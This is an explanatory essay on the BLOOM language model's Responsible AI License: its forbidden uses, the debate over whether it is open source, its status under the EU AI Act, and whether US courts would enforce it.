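# The BLOOM language model and its Responsible AI License: the July 2022 release, the open-source dispute, enforcement and later licenses

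## What did BigScience release, and what does the license forbid?

BLOOM is a large language model that generates text in 46 natural languages and 13 programming languages. BigScience, an open research workshop coordinated by the AI company Hugging Face, released it on July 12, 2022. Anyone who accepted the BigScience RAIL License v1.0 (the BLOOM license) could download it. RAIL stands for Responsible AI License. The license gives users broad rights to run, change and share BLOOM, but it forbids 13 kinds of use. People have argued ever since over whether a model with such restrictions is open source and whether anyone can enforce them.

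A language model learns by predicting the next word of a text, an enormous number of times. After each prediction, software compares the predicted word with the real one and adjusts the model's parameters. CNRS's *Release of largest trained open-science multilingual language model ever*, a press release from the French national research center, compares the task to the word suggestions on a phone keyboard. The parameters, or weights, are the numbers that remain when training ends. BLOOM has 176 billion of them, in a 329-gigabyte file. Anyone with that file and the hardware can run the model, retrain it or pass it on without asking its makers.

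A developer who gives away the weights but wants to limit how people use them therefore needs a means of control outside the model, such as a license. *Behavioral Use Licensing for Responsible AI* (Contractor, McDuff and colleagues, 2022) describes a license as a contract in which the owner of a right, such as a copyright or a patent, permits someone else to use what the right protects. The owner can limit the permission to a territory or a period, require a royalty, or set rules about behavior.

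### Who built BLOOM

Hugging Face, a French-American company that hosts a large public collection of AI models, launched BigScience in the spring of 2021. The motive, according to *BLOOM* (Le Scao, Fan and colleagues, 2022), was that most researchers had no part in developing large language models, because only well-funded organizations could afford to train them and most of those organizations kept the results from the public.

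Two French public bodies, CNRS and the computing agency GENCI, gave BigScience computing time worth an estimated €3 million on Jean Zay, a publicly funded supercomputer south of Paris. The final training run lasted 117 days, from March 11 to July 6, 2022, according to Hugging Face's *Introducing The World's Largest Open Multilingual Language Model* (2022). It used 384 graphics processors and 1.61 terabytes of text. The text included about 485 gigabytes of English but only about 170 kilobytes of Chitumbuka, a Bantu language.

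More than 1,000 researchers from over 70 countries took part in BigScience, according to the release announcement. Some months later, Le Scao and colleagues counted more than 1,200 registered participants from 38 countries, hundreds of whom contributed directly to something the project released. The later figures are probably more careful. The participants included lawyers, philosophers and anthropologists as well as computer scientists, which helps explain why a project to train a model also produced a charter and a new license.

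### The choice in 2022

A developer with a finished model had to decide who would get what. Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, later sorted the options into six levels: fully closed, staged release, hosted access, access through the cloud or an API, downloadable, and fully open. (An API is a connection through which a customer's program sends text to the developer's computers and receives the model's reply.)

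OpenAI had moved towards closed releases. When it announced GPT-2 in early 2019, it at first published only a much smaller version and held back the full weights, citing the danger of deceptive, biased or abusive text at scale. It then released larger versions in stages, and the full model that November. It kept the weights of its next model, GPT-3, private and gave researchers access only through an API. A developer who keeps the weights private can cut off a customer who misbehaves, but outsiders cannot study the model's internals.

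Meta took a middle course with OPT-175B, a model almost the same size as BLOOM that it released on May 3, 2022. It shared the weights outside the company but chose who received them. Meta AI's *Democratizing access to large scale language models with OPT-175B* announced a noncommercial license and said that researchers in academia, government, civil society and industrial laboratories could apply for access. By July 26, more than 4,500 individuals and institutions had applied and Meta had admitted 668 entities, according to Meta AI's *Applications of Meta’s OPT-175B* (2022). That is about one in seven, if each admission answered a single request.

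BigScience's own values, rather than any law, kept it from releasing the weights under an ordinary open source license with no limits on use. Carlos Muñoz Ferrandis, a lawyer at Hugging Face, told Analytics India Magazine that this was "not possible" because of what people might do with such a model. He added that the standard definition of open source does not allow ethical bans on use. BigScience did release BLOOM's source code under an open source license, Apache 2.0.

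### From the charter to the license

BigScience had set those values down in an Ethical Charter. According to Jernite, Pistilli and Muñoz Ferrandis (2022) in *Social Context of LLMs*, participants from several disciplines spent months on it and settled on inclusivity, diversity, reproducibility, openness and responsibility. They worked by consensus, which for them meant talking until they had dealt with every major objection. They intended the charter as a "pivot" for drafting later documents, including the license. Openness and responsibility conflict once there is a model to release, and the charter does not resolve the conflict. BigScience promised in it to release the model openly, "taking into account the risks". The charter does not list forbidden uses. Its drafters conceded that they could not foresee every use and referred readers to the license and the model card.

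A model card describes how developers made a model, what they meant it for and where it fails. In BLOOM's card, BigScience (2022) put all high-stakes settings out of scope because the model writes text that looks factual but may be wrong. Examples include biomedicine, politics, law and finance, scoring people for jobs, education or credit, and making critical automatic decisions. A separate list of misuses includes spam, disinformation, harassment, impersonation and surveillance without consent.

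A model card alone is not legally binding. The workshop first considered adding a noncommercial license, much as Meta had done. It dropped the idea for two reasons, according to *Social Context of LLMs* (Jernite, Talat and colleagues, 2022). Participants could not define a commercial application, and they found that other features of a use often mattered more to the risk of harm than whether it was commercial. This seems right, since a volunteer could do harm by flooding a forum with fabricated stories, while a company selling translations of instruction manuals would do little. The workshop instead banned particular uses, which it chose based on the model card, the participants' own views, scientific evidence and the European Union's draft AI Act.

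The OECD's *BigScience BLOOM Responsible AI License (RAIL) 1.0*, a catalogue entry in BigScience's own words, gives two grounds for banning a use: the community's ethical or legal concerns, and the model's technical limits. The license puts both kinds of use in one list, so harassment appears alongside tasks that are acceptable when a competent person does them.

### Where the RAIL idea came from

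The RAIL initiative, which began in 2019, developed the BLOOM license with BigScience. The initiative had already published licenses of this kind for source code and end-user software. It defines a RAIL as a license that prohibits certain uses and requires anyone who passes the material on to impose at least the same restrictions.

At FAccT, a conference on fairness and accountability in computing, Danish Contractor and colleagues argued in June 2022 that developers could use contract and intellectual property law to share a model widely while forbidding the applications that seemed most dangerous. (Contractor also co-wrote the article with Jernite and Talat on BLOOM's release.) Companies and institutes had published dozens of ethical guidelines for AI, but nobody outside those bodies could enforce them. Governments can enforce laws, but they pass them slowly, often well after the technology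 has arrived. Contract and intellectual property law already exist, and they let an owner attach conditions to a work on the day of release.

To show that this was feasible, the authors drafted clauses. Some turned principles from the Montreal Declaration, a statement on responsible AI, into contract terms. Others drew on the factsheets that IBM publishes about individual models. According to one factsheet, a weather model was trained on data from the northeastern United States and predicted badly elsewhere, so the matching clause forbids using it for any other region. BigScience likewise based contractual bans on documented weaknesses.

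Contractor and colleagues also warn about vague wording. The license for JSON, a common data format, requires the software to be used "for Good, not Evil", and they point out that most users can persuade themselves that they comply. BigScience's long list of specific uses avoids this problem, although some of its items are vague in other ways.

### What the license grants, and on what terms

The BLOOM license is dated May 19, 2022, about seven weeks before training ended. It is a contract between the user and "the participants of BigScience", and it does not name Hugging Face as a party.

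The license grants broad rights before it sets restrictions. Paragraph 2 gives every user a perpetual, worldwide, royalty-free and irrevocable copyright license to reproduce, sublicense and distribute the model and its derivatives (BigScience, 2022). Paragraph 3 adds a license to any patents that the contributors' work would otherwise infringe. A user who files a lawsuit claiming that BLOOM infringes a patent loses this patent license. Both paragraphs closely follow Apache 2.0 and, on their own, could pass for an open source license.

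Paragraph 1 of the license defines the "Model" as the learned weights, including checkpoints saved during training, and "Complementary Material" as the source code and scripts that define, run or evaluate the model. Software licenses usually treat the two together. Here, the copyright and patent grants cover both, but the bans on certain uses apply only to the model and its derivatives. BigScience had built on code that was already open source and left that code unrestricted. The license does not cover the training data.

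The license's definition of a derivative covers modified versions of BLOOM and any other model that someone creates by transferring patterns from BLOOM's weights, internal activations or output in order to make the other model perform similarly. BigScience (2022) names two techniques for doing this. One is distillation, in which a developer trains a second model, usually a smaller one, to imitate the first. The other is training on synthetic data, meaning text that BLOOM has written. For example, if a company has BLOOM answer a million questions and trains its own small model on the answers so that it responds as BLOOM does, the small model counts as a derivative and the bans apply to it, even though it contains none of BLOOM's weights. A model that picks up some BLOOM text from the open web by accident would seem to fall outside the definition, because the text wasn't used in order to make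 the model perform like BLOOM.

Paragraph 4 makes the bans travel. Anyone who distributes BLOOM or a derivative must meet four conditions:

- 4.a: put the use restrictions, as an enforceable provision, into any legal agreement that governs the model, and notify later users of them
- 4.b: give recipients a copy of the license
- 4.c: mark any modified files
- 4.d: keep the existing copyright and attribution notices

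Distribution includes offering the model as an online service, so a company cannot avoid these duties by keeping the weights on its own servers. The GNU General Public License, a well-known open source license, uses a similar mechanism to require people who share modified software to keep it open. BigScience used it to pass on restrictions rather than freedoms.

A distributor may charge money and set different terms for its own modifications, but the bans still apply. When Louis-P asked about business use in the Hugging Face forum thread *bigscience BLOOM is a non-commercial model??*, a BigScience member replied that the license does not exclude commercial applications in general, but that its restrictions carry over to any product built with the model. *Machine Learning Model Licenses*, a chapter in The Turing Way, a community handbook on research practice, reports that BigScience, in its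 FAQ on the license, kept the discretion to make exceptions to the bans.

Paragraph 5 forbids using the model or its derivatives for anything listed in Attachment A. "Use" includes running, training, fine-tuning and evaluating the model, as well as creating content with it. Users must also require their own users to comply, a duty toward downstream users that also appears in paragraph 4.a.

Under paragraph 6, BigScience claims no rights in the text the model generates. The user is accountable for that text and its later uses, none of which may violate the license. The restrictions therefore apply to the output as well as the weights. For example, someone who generates a harmless paragraph and later uses it to harass a colleague has violated the license.

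Under paragraph 7, BigScience reserves the right, as far as the law allows, to restrict use that violates the license ("remotely or otherwise"), update the model electronically and modify its output. Users must make reasonable efforts to run the latest version. The host of an online service can restrict use by blocking an account, but the license specifies no mechanism for exercising these powers over a copy on somebody else's disk. The sample license by Contractor and colleagues went further, with a right to terminate after a breach and to disable the software through built-in instructions. The BLOOM license includes neither right, and its only termination clause concerns patent suits. *BigScience Open RAIL-M License*, by Muñoz Ferrandis and Contractor, discusses the same paragraph in the general version of August 2022 and leaves it to the licensor to decide whether and how to act.

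The remaining paragraphs are conventional. They withhold trademark rights, exclude warranties and most liability, and keep the rest of the license in force if one provision is invalid.

### The 13 forbidden uses

Attachment A lists the bans as items (a) to (m), in no evident order. They fall into four groups.

| Type | Forbidden uses |
|---|---|
| Illegality and harm to minors | (a) any use that violates applicable law; (b) exploiting or harming minors, or attempting to |
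| Deception and attacks on people | (c) verifiably false information, with the purpose of harming others; (d) personal information that can serve to harm someone; (e) machine-generated text without a disclosure; (f) defamation, disparagement and harassment; (g) impersonation |
| Discrimination and manipulation | (i) discriminating against or harming people on the basis of social behavior or personal characteristics; (j) exploiting the vulnerabilities of a group to distort behavior harmfully; (k) discrimination on legally protected grounds |
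| High-stakes decisions and advice | (h) fully automated decisions that damage a person's legal rights or create binding obligations; (l) medical advice and the interpretation of medical results; (m) information for use in justice, law enforcement, immigration or asylum processes |

The draft AI Act clearly influenced parts of the license. Item (j) repeats a prohibition in article 5 of the draft almost word for word, and the fields in item (m) match entries in the draft's annex of high-risk uses.

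The items differ in whether a breach requires intent or harm. Item (c) requires a purpose of harming others, so a false statement made in good faith does not breach it. Items (i) and (k) also cover any use that "has the effect of" discriminating, so a company could breach them with a screening tool it believed to be fair. Items (e), (l) and (m) do not require harm.

Item (e) restricts the widest range of everyday uses. It forbids users from generating or spreading content "in any context" without "expressly and intelligibly disclaiming that the text is machine generated" (the drafters evidently meant "declaring"). Read literally, it covers product descriptions and birthday poems as well as fake news stories. When yjernite invited comments on BigScience's behalf in *Community feedback on the BLOOM Responsible AI License*, a researcher objected that the clause threatened the entire field of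 linguistic steganography. The field studies how to hide a secret message in ordinary-looking text, for example to get it past a censor, and labeling the text as machine-generated defeats the purpose. A BigScience member thanked the researcher and promised to discuss the point with others in the workshop.

Item (l) forbids using the model "to provide medical advice and medical results interpretation", with no exception for accurate advice or for a doctor who checks every answer. The concern is BLOOM's unreliability, and the ban makes good sense for the model released in July 2022. But the ban also covers every derivative, including one that a later developer has trained and tested for medical work, unless BigScience grants an exception.

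Item (m) covers information intended for "administration of justice, law enforcement, immigration or asylum processes". Its example, predicting that an individual will commit fraud or another crime, suggests that the drafters had profiling by the authorities in mind, but the wording is broader. A free model with 46 languages looks well suited to helping a refugee charity translate a claimant's statement for an asylum hearing. Read literally, however, the license would forbid the charity from using BLOOM this way, because it would be generating information for an asylum process.

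The license does not ban every use that the model card warns against. Attachment A has no item on finance, politics or spam as such, so people may use BLOOM in those fields as long as they comply with the other items. A bank that used the model to draft investment advice and labeled the text as machine-generated would be disregarding the model card, but that alone would not violate the license.

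## Can a license that forbids some uses be open source?

The BLOOM license does not meet the existing definitions of open source and free software, and the people who wrote it agree. People still disagree about whether those definitions, which programmers wrote for software, suit AI models. Those who argue about the license often confuse these two questions.

### The existing definitions

The usual test for an open-source license is the Open Source Definition, ten criteria that the nonprofit Open Source Initiative (OSI) maintains and applies to licenses. A license must not discriminate against persons or groups (criterion 5) or keep anyone from using the program in a "specific field of endeavor", such as business or genetic research (criterion 6).

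Attachment A clearly fails criterion 6 of the Open Source Definition, which bars discrimination against fields of endeavor. Item (l) prohibits using BLOOM for medical advice, and item (m) prohibits using it for the work of the courts, the police and the immigration authorities. It is harder to say whether Attachment A fails criterion 5, which bars discrimination against persons or groups. Attachment A names no person or group, and a police officer may still use BLOOM for tasks unrelated to policing, such as translating a recipe. But item (m) leaves an immigration office with few uses for the model.

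The Open Source Initiative's *The Open Source Definition (Annotated)* (2006) suggests that even item (a), which bans only uses that are already illegal, is incompatible with an open source license. Its notes on criterion 5 allow a license to remind users to obey export laws, but not to incorporate those restrictions itself. The difference matters because item (a) makes breaking any applicable law a breach of the license as well. For example, a journalist who used BLOOM to write a leaflet prohibited by local censorship law would violate both the law and the license.

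The OSI's stated reason for criterion 6, to stop licenses from shutting out commercial users, is narrower than the rule itself. The BLOOM license allows commercial use, so a defender could say that it respects the purpose of the criterion while breaking its wording. But the example of genetic research suggests that the OSI had more than commerce in mind.

The Free Software Foundation (FSF), which publishes the GNU licenses, has its own definition of free software, made up of four freedoms. Freedom 0 is the freedom to run a program "as you wish, for any purpose". The developer Christopher Moran quotes it in a 2021 essay in The Gradient, *Machine Learning, Ethics, and Open Source Licensing (Part II/II)*, along with a justification by the FSF's founder, Richard Stallman, who argued that people use programs to do practical jobs, so they need control over the job and therefore over the program.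 He accepted tighter licenses for art and statements of opinion, which don't do practical jobs. A language model that drafts letters and translates documents does, so it belongs with the programs. Because the BLOOM license forbids some uses, it doesn't meet the FSF's definition either.

The license's drafters never claimed that it met the Open Source Initiative's (OSI) definition of open source. After BLOOM's release, according to Muñoz Ferrandis and Contractor, people kept asking whether the model was open, which was not clear from the name "RAIL". In an August 2022 post, the RAIL initiative therefore proposed the prefix "Open" for any RAIL that offers a model free of charge and lets people relicense it if they keep the use restrictions. Under use restrictions, a table in the post has "No (OSI)" for Apache 2.0 and other open source licenses and "Yes" for every kind of RAIL, and a note names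 the OSI's definition as the reference point.

The table shows only indirectly that these licenses are not open source. The RAIL Initiative concedes it outright in its FAQ, which says in capital letters that they "ARE NOT OPEN SOURCE LICENSES" by the OSI's definition. It adds that nobody can pass on an OpenRAIL model, or a derivative of one, under an open source license, because the bans have to stay attached. In *Responsible AI licenses*, a post for the OECD, Contractor likewise wrote that BLOOM "does not use an open source license".

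Others used the term more loosely. *The Growth of responsible AI licensing* (2023), from Open Future, a think tank that works on openness, cited BLOOM as one of the models that showed "open (source) development" of advanced AI was possible. The AI Alliance's *Defining open source AI* offers a working definition for the industry, and its examples include StarCoder, a code-writing model under a RAIL. This usage could mislead a company into thinking it may use such a model for any purpose.

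### Should the definitions change for AI?

Moran argued that machine learning differs from other software in ways that matter for licensing. An ordinary program's value lies in its source code, which anyone can cheaply turn into a working program, whereas an AI system's value lies mostly in its weights, which can cost millions of dollars to produce. Moran also noted that a uniform rule against use restrictions suits a huge project such as Linux, which would become unmanageable if every contributor added a personal ban. But many projects have only one or a few main authors, who are more like an artist choosing license terms for a picture. The point about weights applies well to BLOOM, but the point about authors does not, since hundreds of people built the model. They avoided a buildup of personal bans by agreeing on a single list of restrictions.

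BigScience argues in its OECD catalogue entry that an open license does not by itself make use responsible. It wrote that openness and responsible use may cause "friction" but are not mutually exclusive. Few critics would deny this. Their objection is that a license is the wrong place to deal with irresponsible use.

There is some evidence that unrestricted sharing can have bad results. In *On the emerging landscape of open AI*, Tarkowski, Open Future's director of strategy, describes a study of photographs that people had shared under open licenses and others had gathered into datasets for training face recognition systems. Tarkowski regards the unethical uses that followed as a side effect of open sharing.

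The defenders also argue that without such licenses, some work might not be released at all. According to the RAIL Initiative's *Responsible AI Licenses*, losing control over their work once it is released can put researchers in a moral dilemma and hold them back from sharing it. Muñoz Ferrandis (2023), in *Responsible AI Licenses*, a column that Jernite and Contractor reviewed, says that a worried developer previously had almost no option except to close access. On this view, a RAIL should be compared with no public release rather than with Apache 2.0.

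BigScience's history partly supports this. The noncommercial license it first considered would also have failed criterion 6 and shut out businesses altogether. But the argument applies only to developers who would otherwise have held back, and it is hard to know how many there are. Google released its T5 model without such bans, and the research group EleutherAI did the same with its Pythia models. The RAIL Initiative itself tells developers to use an open source license if they think it suits their model better.

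### The case against lists of banned uses

Critics ask who should write the list and whether anyone can write it well. The lawyer Luis Villa pointed out on the software company Sonar's website that statutes on crime and product liability typically run to hundreds of pages, with thousands more of case law interpreting them. A one-page version will forbid too much in some places and too little in others. Even developers who liked the approach disagreed about the items. The makers of the image generator Stable Diffusion dropped items (e) and (g), on labeling and impersonation, when they adapted the license.

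Singhal (2024), of the Free Software Foundation Europe, concluded in a conference talk that ethical checks belong in regulation, not in software licenses. The RAIL authors answer that regulation comes too late. In *Ethical Licenses Talking Points*, Mitchell responds to the complaint that ethical rules are hard to write: "So is writing software." People can report faults in the rules and share corrections, as they do with code. However, BLOOM's license has no clause that lets users switch to a corrected Attachment A, so a mistake in the list stays with BLOOM and all its derivatives unless BigScience relicenses the model.

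Mitchell, a lawyer, also responds to the objection that ethical licenses reduce adoption. "That's the point," he says, because the license has failed if unethical people adopt the software. But a ban also turns away people with good purposes.

The researcher who told BigScience that item (e) threatened linguistic steganography was one of them. In this technique, a language model proposes several natural ways to continue a text, and the sender encodes a secret message by choosing among them. If the model offers "sunny" and "warm" as the next word, for example, "sunny" can stand for a 0 and "warm" for a 1, and a recipient with the same model can recover the digits. A censor would see only a remark about the weather, but the label that item (e) requires could draw attention to it.

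In the thread that yjernite opened, the researcher admitted that existing systems were only demonstrations, but thought they could become effective tools against censorship. Muñoz Ferrandis and Contractor's general reply to such cases is that anyone with a harmless but forbidden use can ask the licensor for permission. That might work for a hospital with a legal department, but it is a poor solution for someone hiding from a censor, who would first have to explain the plan to a stranger. An exception for research would have answered at least part of the objection.

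Each developer can also write a different list of restrictions in Attachment A. Villa asked whether each version is then a separate license and whether people can combine models whose lists differ. Since a RAIL requires later users to keep at least the same restrictions, someone who merges two RAIL models could probably comply by attaching both lists. The merged model would then be subject to every ban on either list, and each further merger could add more, a problem that does not arise when merging models under Apache 2.0.

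### The fight over the word "open"

In September 2022, Open Future's *Notes on BLOOM, RAIL, and openness of AI* presented BLOOM and Stable Diffusion as signs that a new approach to open licensing was emerging. On the OSI's blog, Tarkowski wrote that whether to revisit the existing frameworks and "embrace responsible licensing as a flavor of open" was a more important question than whether a RAIL is really open. He did not answer it, and listed enforcement, governance and the proliferation of licenses among the issues to settle.

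GitLab, which makes a platform for software developers, reviewed the general version of the BLOOM license in *RAIL-M is an imperfectly good start for AI model licenses* (2023) and called the label "open" misleading. It said the drafters had confused free access and flexible redistribution with openness, and worried that the bans might conflict with future AI laws. GitLab still judged the license a net benefit because it encourages developers to consider how people might abuse their models. Villa took a middle position, arguing that the license fails the OSI's definition but is open in "several colloquial senses" because people can widely use and modify what it covers.

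The OSI held a webinar on the question, *Should OpenRAIL licenses be considered OS AI Licenses?*, with Contractor, Villa, Daniel McDuff and Jenny Lee. They discussed whether open source AI requires opening the data, model and code, and whether any future definition could allow use restrictions. The OSI's summary reports no agreement, but it includes a suggestion to keep the term "open source" undiluted and call models with use restrictions "responsible source". This seems sensible. The RAIL Initiative says its main aim is not to "evangelize what is open", so it would lose little by giving up the word, and users would know from the new name to look for restrictions.

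### The Open Source AI Definition

In October 2024 the Open Source Initiative adopted version 1.0 of its Open Source AI Definition, which requires that people be free to use a system "for any purpose and without having to ask for permission". The BLOOM license does not meet either condition, since it bans some purposes and anyone affected by an overly broad ban has to ask for permission.

According to *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0*, the Open Source Initiative (OSI) wrote the new definition because of a problem with criterion 2 of the old one, which requires source code in the form that a programmer would prefer for making changes. Nobody had a clear answer to what that form is for an AI system. Doubts about the freedom to use software for any purpose did not prompt the change. In an early draft, version 0.0.5, the OSI set responsible use aside as "a separate conversation" that includes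 government regulation. It thus declined to address the defenders' main argument.

Under the Open Source AI Definition, the preferred form for modifying a system consists of the weights, the complete code for training and running it, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. When the Open Source Initiative examined existing models, it found that BLOOM would pass if BigScience changed the license. Meta's Llama 2, Microsoft's Phi-2 and Mistral's Mixtral failed because they lacked required components.

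A participant in the OSI's forum thread *Open Source AI needs to require data to be viable* accepted that BLOOMZ, a version of BLOOM that follows instructions, does not count as open source. But the participant complained that Mistral could release weights under Apache 2.0, disclose none of the data and code behind them, and still benefit from the open-source label. BLOOM is more open for a researcher who wants to know how a model was made, while Mistral's model is more open for a company that wants to build a medical product.

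### The Free Software Foundation's statement

The FSF addressed RAILs directly in April 2026. *RAIL* (wxie, 2026) reproduces the FSF's summary, which calls any software license that denies users their freedom nonfree and unethical "by definition". Stated this way, the conclusion follows from freedom 0 alone and will persuade only people who already accept that freedom.

The statement also makes arguments that do not depend on the definition. Slashdot's *Free Software Foundation Says 'Responsible AI' Licenses Which Restrict Harmful Uses are…* quotes them at length. One is that RAILs do not require developers to release the complete training inputs, training settings, trained model and source code, all of which users need to control their own computing. A developer can therefore adopt a RAIL, advertise a model as responsible and keep all of these secret. Another is that a ban also stops people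 from using a program for the common good. The FSF would rather fight injustice through public support for free software and strong copyleft licenses such as the GNU General Public License.

The point about source code and training data is correct but not specific to RAILs. Apache 2.0 does not require anyone to disclose source code either, and the FSF accepts it as a free software license. The point also does not describe BLOOM's release very well, because BigScience published its code and, in the OSI's judgment, enough information about its data. The FSF has a higher standard for data. According to FOSS Force, it calls a machine learning application free only if all the training data and the scripts that process it respect the same four freedoms. A new license for BLOOM's weights alone would not meet that standard.

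Some Slashdot readers objected that the FSF's own licenses also impose restrictions. The GNU General Public License sets conditions on sharing software but lets anyone run it for any purpose. The FSF's deeper concern is who makes the rules. Slashdot reported that when the FSF rejected Meta's license for Llama 3.1 in January 2025, it objected that the terms gave licensors powers that only democratically elected governments should exercise, through lawmaking.

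### The European Union's exemption

In the European Union, whether a license counts as open source affects a developer's legal duties. The AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation for the authorities, give documentation to companies that build on the model and, if they are based outside the EU, appoint a representative there. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that providers are exempt from these three duties if they release the model free of charge under a free and open-source license and publish its weights and information about its architecture and use. They still need a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data. The exemption does not cover models with systemic risk, which the Commission presumes to include any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations.

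The exemption matters for BLOOM because training it took about 4 × 10^23 operations, above the 10^23 at which the Commission generally considers a model general-purpose. This estimate assumes roughly six operations per parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word), and BigScience trained BLOOM on about 366 billion tokens. Because BLOOM came out before August 2025, its provider has until August 2, 2027 to comply.

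In its guidelines, the European Commission (2025) says the license should allow use without restrictions, except those that secure attribution and distribution on the same or comparable terms. Noncommercial and research-only licenses do not qualify, and neither do licenses that require a separate agreement above a certain number of users or for specific commercial uses. Unlike the OSI and the FSF, however, the Commission allows licensors to include "specific, safety-oriented terms" against uses that would pose a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights. These terms must be proportionate to the risk and based on objective, nondiscriminatory criteria.

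These passages are hard to reconcile, though the more specific one presumably prevails. If so, parts of Attachment A have a good chance of qualifying. Items (i) and (k), on discrimination, item (h), on fully automated decisions, and the ban on predicting that an individual will commit a crime all protect fundamental rights. But item (m) also stops a charity from using the model to translate an asylum claim, and item (e) requires a label even on a birthday poem. Neither seems proportionate, and a provider might lose the exemption over a single overbroad item.

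The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. Until it does, a developer who wants both a RAIL and the exemption would be wise to drop item (e) and narrow item (m).

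## Can the restrictions be enforced?

The restrictions can probably be enforced in only a few cases. A court would be most likely to enforce them against a company that accepted the license itself and then broke a specific ban. The license is much weaker against people who get the model from somebody else, and BigScience has no reliable way to find out what they do with it. Henderson and Lemley (2025), in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, knew of no developer that had gone to court over a ban of this kind.

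Suppose a software firm downloads BLOOM, accepts the license and fine-tunes the model (trains it further) on medical text. It sells the result to a clinic, which uses it to run a chatbot on the clinic's own server. The chatbot tells a patient to double the dose of a heart drug. Item (l) of Attachment A forbids using BLOOM or any derivative to provide medical advice. In principle, four claims are possible.

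| Who acts | Against whom | On what ground |
|---|---|---|
| BigScience's participants | The firm | Breach of contract, if the firm did not pass on the bans or require the clinic to comply; perhaps copyright infringement |
| BigScience's participants | The clinic | Copyright infringement, or breach of contract if the clinic agreed to the license |
| The firm | The clinic | Breach of the agreement between them, if it includes the bans |
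| The patient | The clinic | Negligence or malpractice, whatever the license says; under the license only if a court lets outsiders enforce it |

The firm may have the simplest claim against the clinic, but it has little reason to sue because it sold the model for this purpose.

### Does copyright protect the weights?

Copyright binds people whether or not they have agreed to a license. If BigScience holds a copyright in BLOOM's weights, a clinic needs the permission granted by the license to copy them onto its server. If nobody holds a copyright in the weights, the clinic may copy them unless it has agreed not to.

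Henderson and Lemley, a computer scientist and a law professor, think that US copyright law probably does not protect weights. The US Copyright Office requires that a human "actually formed" the expressive elements of a work. It compares someone who prompts an image generator to a customer giving instructions to an artist, because the machine decides how to carry them out. People who train a model are in much the same position, because they choose the data and the method but software sets the weights. Copyright also excludes procedures and methods of operation, and weights are in effect a procedure for turning an input into an output.

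US courts treat copying object code, the ones and zeros that a computer runs, as infringement, even though hardly anyone can read it. An opponent could argue that weights should be treated the same way. Henderson and Lemley reply that object code is translated from text that a programmer wrote, whereas nobody writes weights. The distinction is persuasive, though a court might see more authorship than they do in the choices that shape a model.

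A developer could instead claim copyright in the selection of the training data. US law protects a collection only if someone selected or arranged it creatively, and scraping everything available does not qualify. BigScience would have a better case than most, since it assembled text in 46 languages from documented sources. But it would also have to show that the weights are substantially similar to that collection, which Henderson and Lemley expect to be rare. Copyright is more likely to protect the software that runs a model, but that would not help BigScience because the bans do not cover BLOOM's code.

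This analysis is a prediction about US law, although Henderson and Lemley cite scholars who raise similar doubts about Canadian and EU law. If Henderson and Lemley are right, models like BLOOM are more open in practice than their licenses suggest, because the developers cannot effectively control how people use them.

### Infringement or a broken promise?

Even if a court found a copyright in the weights, BigScience would still have to show that the clinic infringed it. US courts distinguish between conditions, which limit the permission a license gives, and covenants, which are promises made alongside it. Breaking a condition can infringe copyright, while breaking a covenant is only a breach of contract. In *Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008), a federal appeals court held that terms in an open source license were enforceable conditions. Another appeals court ruled in 2010 that breaking a term can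 be infringement if the term is connected to one of the copyright owner's rights, such as the right to copy or distribute the work.

Some of the BLOOM license's wording reads like a condition and some like a promise. BigScience permits distribution "provided that" the distributor meets the conditions in paragraph 4, so the firm would have a hard time arguing that it had permission to hand over the model without the bans. Attachment A, however, begins "You agree not to use", which reads like a promise, and copyright owners have no exclusive right to give medical advice. BigScience could answer that it made the entire grant "subject to the terms and conditions" of the license, and that the clinic copies the weights whenever it loads the model. Still, a court would probably treat the ban on medical advice as a covenant, and BigScience would then need a contract with the clinic to enforce it.

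### Who has a contract with the clinic?

US courts generally enforce online terms that a user had to click to accept, but not terms that a company only posts on its site. The firm accepted the license, so BigScience can argue that the two have a contract. The clinic, however, dealt only with the firm.

BigScience tried to close this gap by requiring distributors to pass on the bans "as an enforceable provision". Mitchell points out in *Open RAIL-M Is More Unclear Than Scary* that this obliges distributors to make the bans enforceable, not to enforce them, and that the drafters did not say who may enforce them. The drafters also told distributors to "require" their users to comply, without saying whether that means calling out, threatening or suing violators. Mitchell, who could argue either side, was writing about the general August 2022 version of the license, but the BLOOM license contains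 both clauses in the same words. The firm could therefore copy Attachment A into its sales contract, ignore what the clinic does and claim to have done its duty.

BigScience has a better argument if copyright protects the weights. Each contributor grants permission to "You", which the license defines as anyone who uses the model, and the firm must give the clinic a copy of the license. BigScience could argue that the clinic either accepted these terms or had no permission to copy BLOOM. If the weights aren't copyrighted, the clinic can answer that it needed no permission and made no promise to BigScience.

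The patient has even less connection to the license. Mitchell compares this problem to a lawsuit by the Software Freedom Conservancy, a nonprofit, against the television maker Vizio. The Conservancy had bought televisions containing software under the GNU General Public License and demanded the source code that the license entitles recipients to. One way to frame the case is to ask whether buyers can enforce the license, without being parties to it, because it was meant to benefit them. A patient could try the same argument, but nothing in the BLOOM license gives people harmed by a forbidden use a right to sue, and a malpractice claim would be much simpler.

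The chain of agreements ends when somebody passes on only the model's output. Suppose the clinic publishes a million of the chatbot's answers and a stranger trains a new model on them to imitate BLOOM. The license counts that model as a derivative, but the stranger may never have seen the license. According to Henderson and Lemley, when US courts have let restrictions on a product bind later users, the terms were generally attached to a specific thing, such as a copy of a program. Plain text on a website has no such terms attached.

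It is also unclear who would sue on BigScience's side. The license names "the participants of BigScience" as the licensor, but its definitions also include any entity that has rights in the model or distributes it. Hugging Face, which hosts BLOOM, could rely on this wording to sue in its own name. But the firm accused of misusing BLOOM also distributes a version of it, so that firm might count as a licensor too.

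### Could the clinic defeat the claim anyway?

In the United States, contract law is mostly state law, and federal copyright law overrides ("preempts") state-law rights that are equivalent to copyright. This can happen even with material that copyright does not protect, since Congress left some things unprotected so that everyone could use them. BigScience could therefore lose its copyright claim because the weights are unprotected, and then lose its contract claim because enforcing the contract would give it rights equivalent to copyright.

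Courts disagree about when copyright law overrides a contract. In 1996, the appeals court in Chicago held that a simple contract between two parties is not equivalent to copyright, and many courts have followed it. The appeals court in New York took a stricter view in 2022, when it rejected an attempt by the lyrics website Genius to use its terms of service to stop Google from copying its transcriptions. Genius did not own the lyrics. In 2024, a federal judge in California dismissed similar claims by X, formerly Twitter, against a company that had collected public posts. He objected that X was using standard terms imposed on hundreds of millions of people to create a private copyright system.

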